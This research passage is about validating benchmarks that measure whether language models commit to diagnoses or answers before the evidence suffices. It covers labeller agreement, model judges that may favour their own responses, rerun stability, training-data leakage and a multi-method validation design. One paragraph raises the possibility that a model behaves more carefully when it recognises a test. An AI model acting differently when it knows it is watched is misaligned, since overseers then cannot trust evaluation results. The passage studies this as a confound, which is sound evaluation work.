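The validity of a sufficiency point depends on the judgement used to set it. The two psychiatrists who labelled the notes for Presacan and colleagues agreed on whether a note was sufficient in 90.4% of cases. Because both considered most notes sufficient, they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.593. Presacan and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to imbalanced labels and was 0.874.

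The lower figure is more informative here because a test of premature commitment depends on the rarer label. Both psychiatrists called the note insufficient in about 9% of cases, and they disagreed in about 10%. So they agreed on only about half of the notes that either of them called insufficient. A model that gives a diagnosis for one of the disputed notes may therefore be making the same judgement as a competent psychiatrist.

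When both readers considered a note sufficient, they agreed on the earliest sufficient section in 94.1% of cases. However, they had read the whole note first, and hindsight can make an early section look more decisive than it was. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the test lenient, since some premature diagnoses would count as on time.

Small errors in labelling sufficiency points may affect the ranking of models less than they affect the measured rates of premature submission. When five reviewers checked the sufficiency points used by Feng and colleagues, their placements had an average standard deviation of 0.84 turns. Allowing models two turns of leeway greatly reduced many of the rates, but the only change in the order of the nine models was that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B swapped places.

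### Model judges and people

Free-text answers need a judge to label them, and some models do this poorly. Presacan and colleagues tested five models as judges on 149 responses that three of the researchers had already labelled as diagnosing, asking for more information or abstaining. They scored each model by macro-F1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls when a judge applies a label wrongly or misses a case where it belongs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.84. Adding GPT-5.4 to the three researchers as a fourth rater lowered overall agreement only from 0.89 to 0.86.

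The sample was chosen to include many borderline responses, so GPT-5.4 may judge ordinary ones more accurately. However, GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, and it may favour its own responses. Checking its accuracy separately for each model's responses would show whether it does. Contreras avoided this problem by barring judges from rating their own developer's models.

The two model judges used by Handler and colleagues also gave similar scores for meeting the physicians' criteria (correlations of 0.73–0.82), but both could be making the same mistakes.

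A judge can also apply a debatable rule reliably. Under Presacan and colleagues' rules, a reply that gives a "provisional diagnosis" and recommends further evaluation counts as a diagnosis, while one that names a diagnosis and asks how long the symptoms have lasted counts as a request for information. Clinicians could help decide whether these replies differ in how far they commit the doctor who reads them to a diagnosis.

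### Do the results repeat?

Repeating a test with different random seeds can change the results very little. Presacan and colleagues ran their test five times, and the share of insufficient notes that GPT-5.4 diagnosed had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.8 points for Mistral 3.1 24B, which varied most of the four models tested.

Agreement is worse between the two baseline runs by Feng and colleagues, in which Kimi K2.6 had very different rates of premature submission. Among the four models with results from both runs, it dropped from first place to third, and the two rankings correlate at only 0.4. Different settings might explain the change, but the score would then depend heavily on the settings as well as the model.

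Feng and colleagues also shuffled the evidence that came before the sufficiency point. This changed the final outcome in 29–53% of comparisons, more than changing the option letters did. Such changes can cancel out and leave the overall rate about the same, so testers should report both how many outcomes change and how much the rate changes. They also need to rerun unaltered cases, because some outcomes would change anyway.

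Wording can have extreme effects. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what another person believes, in which accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. The new wording also changed the facts, since people can see an object on top of a box, and the result shows that a model can respond to a familiar story and miss such a change. A test of stability under paraphrase should change the wording without changing the right decision.

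Model updates affect some scores more than others. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 had premature rates of 15.8% and 17% in the same run by Feng and colleagues, whereas newer Claude and Gemini models in *AgentAbstain* were much better at abstaining than older ones. Providers can also change a model under the same name without announcing it, so Lin recommends recording the version and date. Rerunning a fixed set of cases at the end of a study would reveal large changes.

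Leakage, where test items appear in a model's training data, could bias the results in either direction. A model that has memorised a MedQA question may detect that the correct option is missing, or it may pick the letter it memorised. Feng and colleagues drew their cases from published reports, so a model that names the fungus ball at turn 7 may be recalling the report. Testers could compare these results with those on unpublished cases. Neither study gives a figure for leakage.

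A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. Researchers could present the same case as an exam question and as an ordinary message, or check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. There don't seem to be published figures on how much this affects premature commitment.

### Changing the price of evidence

Another way to validate a measure is to vary something that should affect it and check whether scores change as predicted. Need-for-closure researchers did this when they compared high scorers on their scale with people under time pressure, noise or tiredness.

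Noise and tiredness have no obvious equivalent for a language model. Time pressure has one, but telling a model to hurry is an instruction, so a quick answer may only show that the model followed it. It is better to state the consequences of asking a question and of answering wrongly, then let the model decide whether to ask. Testers can check that the model registered these consequences by asking about them in a separate copy of the conversation.

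The table shows how many points each of three agents loses on average in the beads task, compared with the better plan at each price.

| What the agent does | 1 point per bead | 5 points per bead |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops after one bead | 3.3 | 0 |
| Always buys a second bead, and a third if the first two differ | 0 | 2.6 |
| Buys more beads only at the lower price | 0 | 0 |

The first agent draws one bead at both prices, which is premature only at the lower price. The third agent draws fewer beads when the price rises and never stops prematurely. An agent that judges the price well should therefore ask fewer questions as they become more expensive, but a valid measure of premature commitment should still give it a score of zero.

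Raising the stakes has the opposite effect. In the table, a wrong answer earns nothing. If it loses 100 points instead, the gain from searching doubles to 9.6 points, and more beads are worth buying at up to about 6.5 points each. Stopping after one bead is then premature at 5 points a bead, even though the evidence is the same.

A time limit should change when a model answers only if it cuts off evidence that the model would otherwise have waited for.

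Passing these checks shows that the measure responds to the right things. Evidence of a lasting difference between models would also require their ranking to stay similar as the penalty for asking questions changes. The models that commit soonest when the penalty is small should also be among the soonest when it is large.

### A complete design

A full validation study could measure two constructs, premature commitment and overconfident decisiveness, by three methods.

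| Method | Incomplete version of a case | Measure of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with a blank for abstaining | A necessary fact is missing | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
| Evidence in a fixed order | The decisive finding never arrives | Confidence stated with the answer, minus accuracy |
| Conversation with a simulated user | The user mentions the decisive fact only if asked | Readers' estimate, from the wording alone, that the answer is right, minus accuracy |

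Every case would also have a complete version that the model should answer. Testers would draw the cases from several subjects, including some outside medicine, and assign them to the three methods at random so that the methods don't differ in content. At least two experts would label each case, and testers would report disputed cases separately.

Comparing responses to the complete and incomplete versions gives a threshold, c, and a sensitivity, d′, for each model and method. If the two versions are equally common and the prompt states equal penalties for both errors, the best threshold is zero, and a negative c means that the model commits too readily. Testers would measure overconfidence only on the complete versions, because any confident answer to an incomplete version is unjustified, and including those answers would make overconfidence overlap with premature commitment by design.

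The six scores produce 15 correlations. Six are between scores for the same construct from different methods, and these should be the highest. Three are between scores for different constructs from the same method, and show how much the method contributes. The remaining six are between scores that share neither construct nor method. The study would also record accuracy, reply length and refusals of harmless requests.

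The next table shows how precisely a study can estimate a correlation of 0.5, if the models are independent.

| Models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

Models from one family are not fully independent, because they share a developer and often much of their training. The two Kimi versions had almost identical premature rates, but the rates for Qwen3 models of different sizes ranged from 35% to 99%. Including more sizes from the same family adds variation, but much of it may be due to differences in ability.

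A standard approximation treats n models, in families of m, as worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)uv)

independent ones, where u and v are the shares of the variation in the two scores that lie between families. If both shares are 0.7, 60 models in 20 families of three are worth about 30, and 60 models in 30 families of two are worth about 40. Spreading the sample over more developers is therefore better than testing every version from a few.

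Keeping one model per family would avoid the problem but waste data. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, instead resampled whole families. They repeatedly drew families at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result using all the models in each family drawn. A result that changes a lot from one draw to the next depends on too few families.

About 60 models from 30 families would be a reasonable target. That would still give an interval of about 0.22 to 0.70 around a correlation of 0.5, so the main comparison should be between averages of several correlations rather than single ones. Before collecting data, the researchers should commit to treating any of these results as evidence against the measure:

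- Scores for premature commitment agree across methods no better than different constructs measured by the same method.
- The agreement disappears after accounting for accuracy, reply length and refusals.
- The number of questions doesn't respond to their price or to the stakes, or the scores change with option letters and harmless rewording.
- The models come in a different order on new cases, or when clinicians replace the model judges.

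If the only problem were that the methods disagreed, each test could still be useful for its own kind of task. For example, a clinic that wants a model to fill in multiple-choice forms could rely on the multiple-choice test, as long as it didn't assume the model would be equally careful in conversation.
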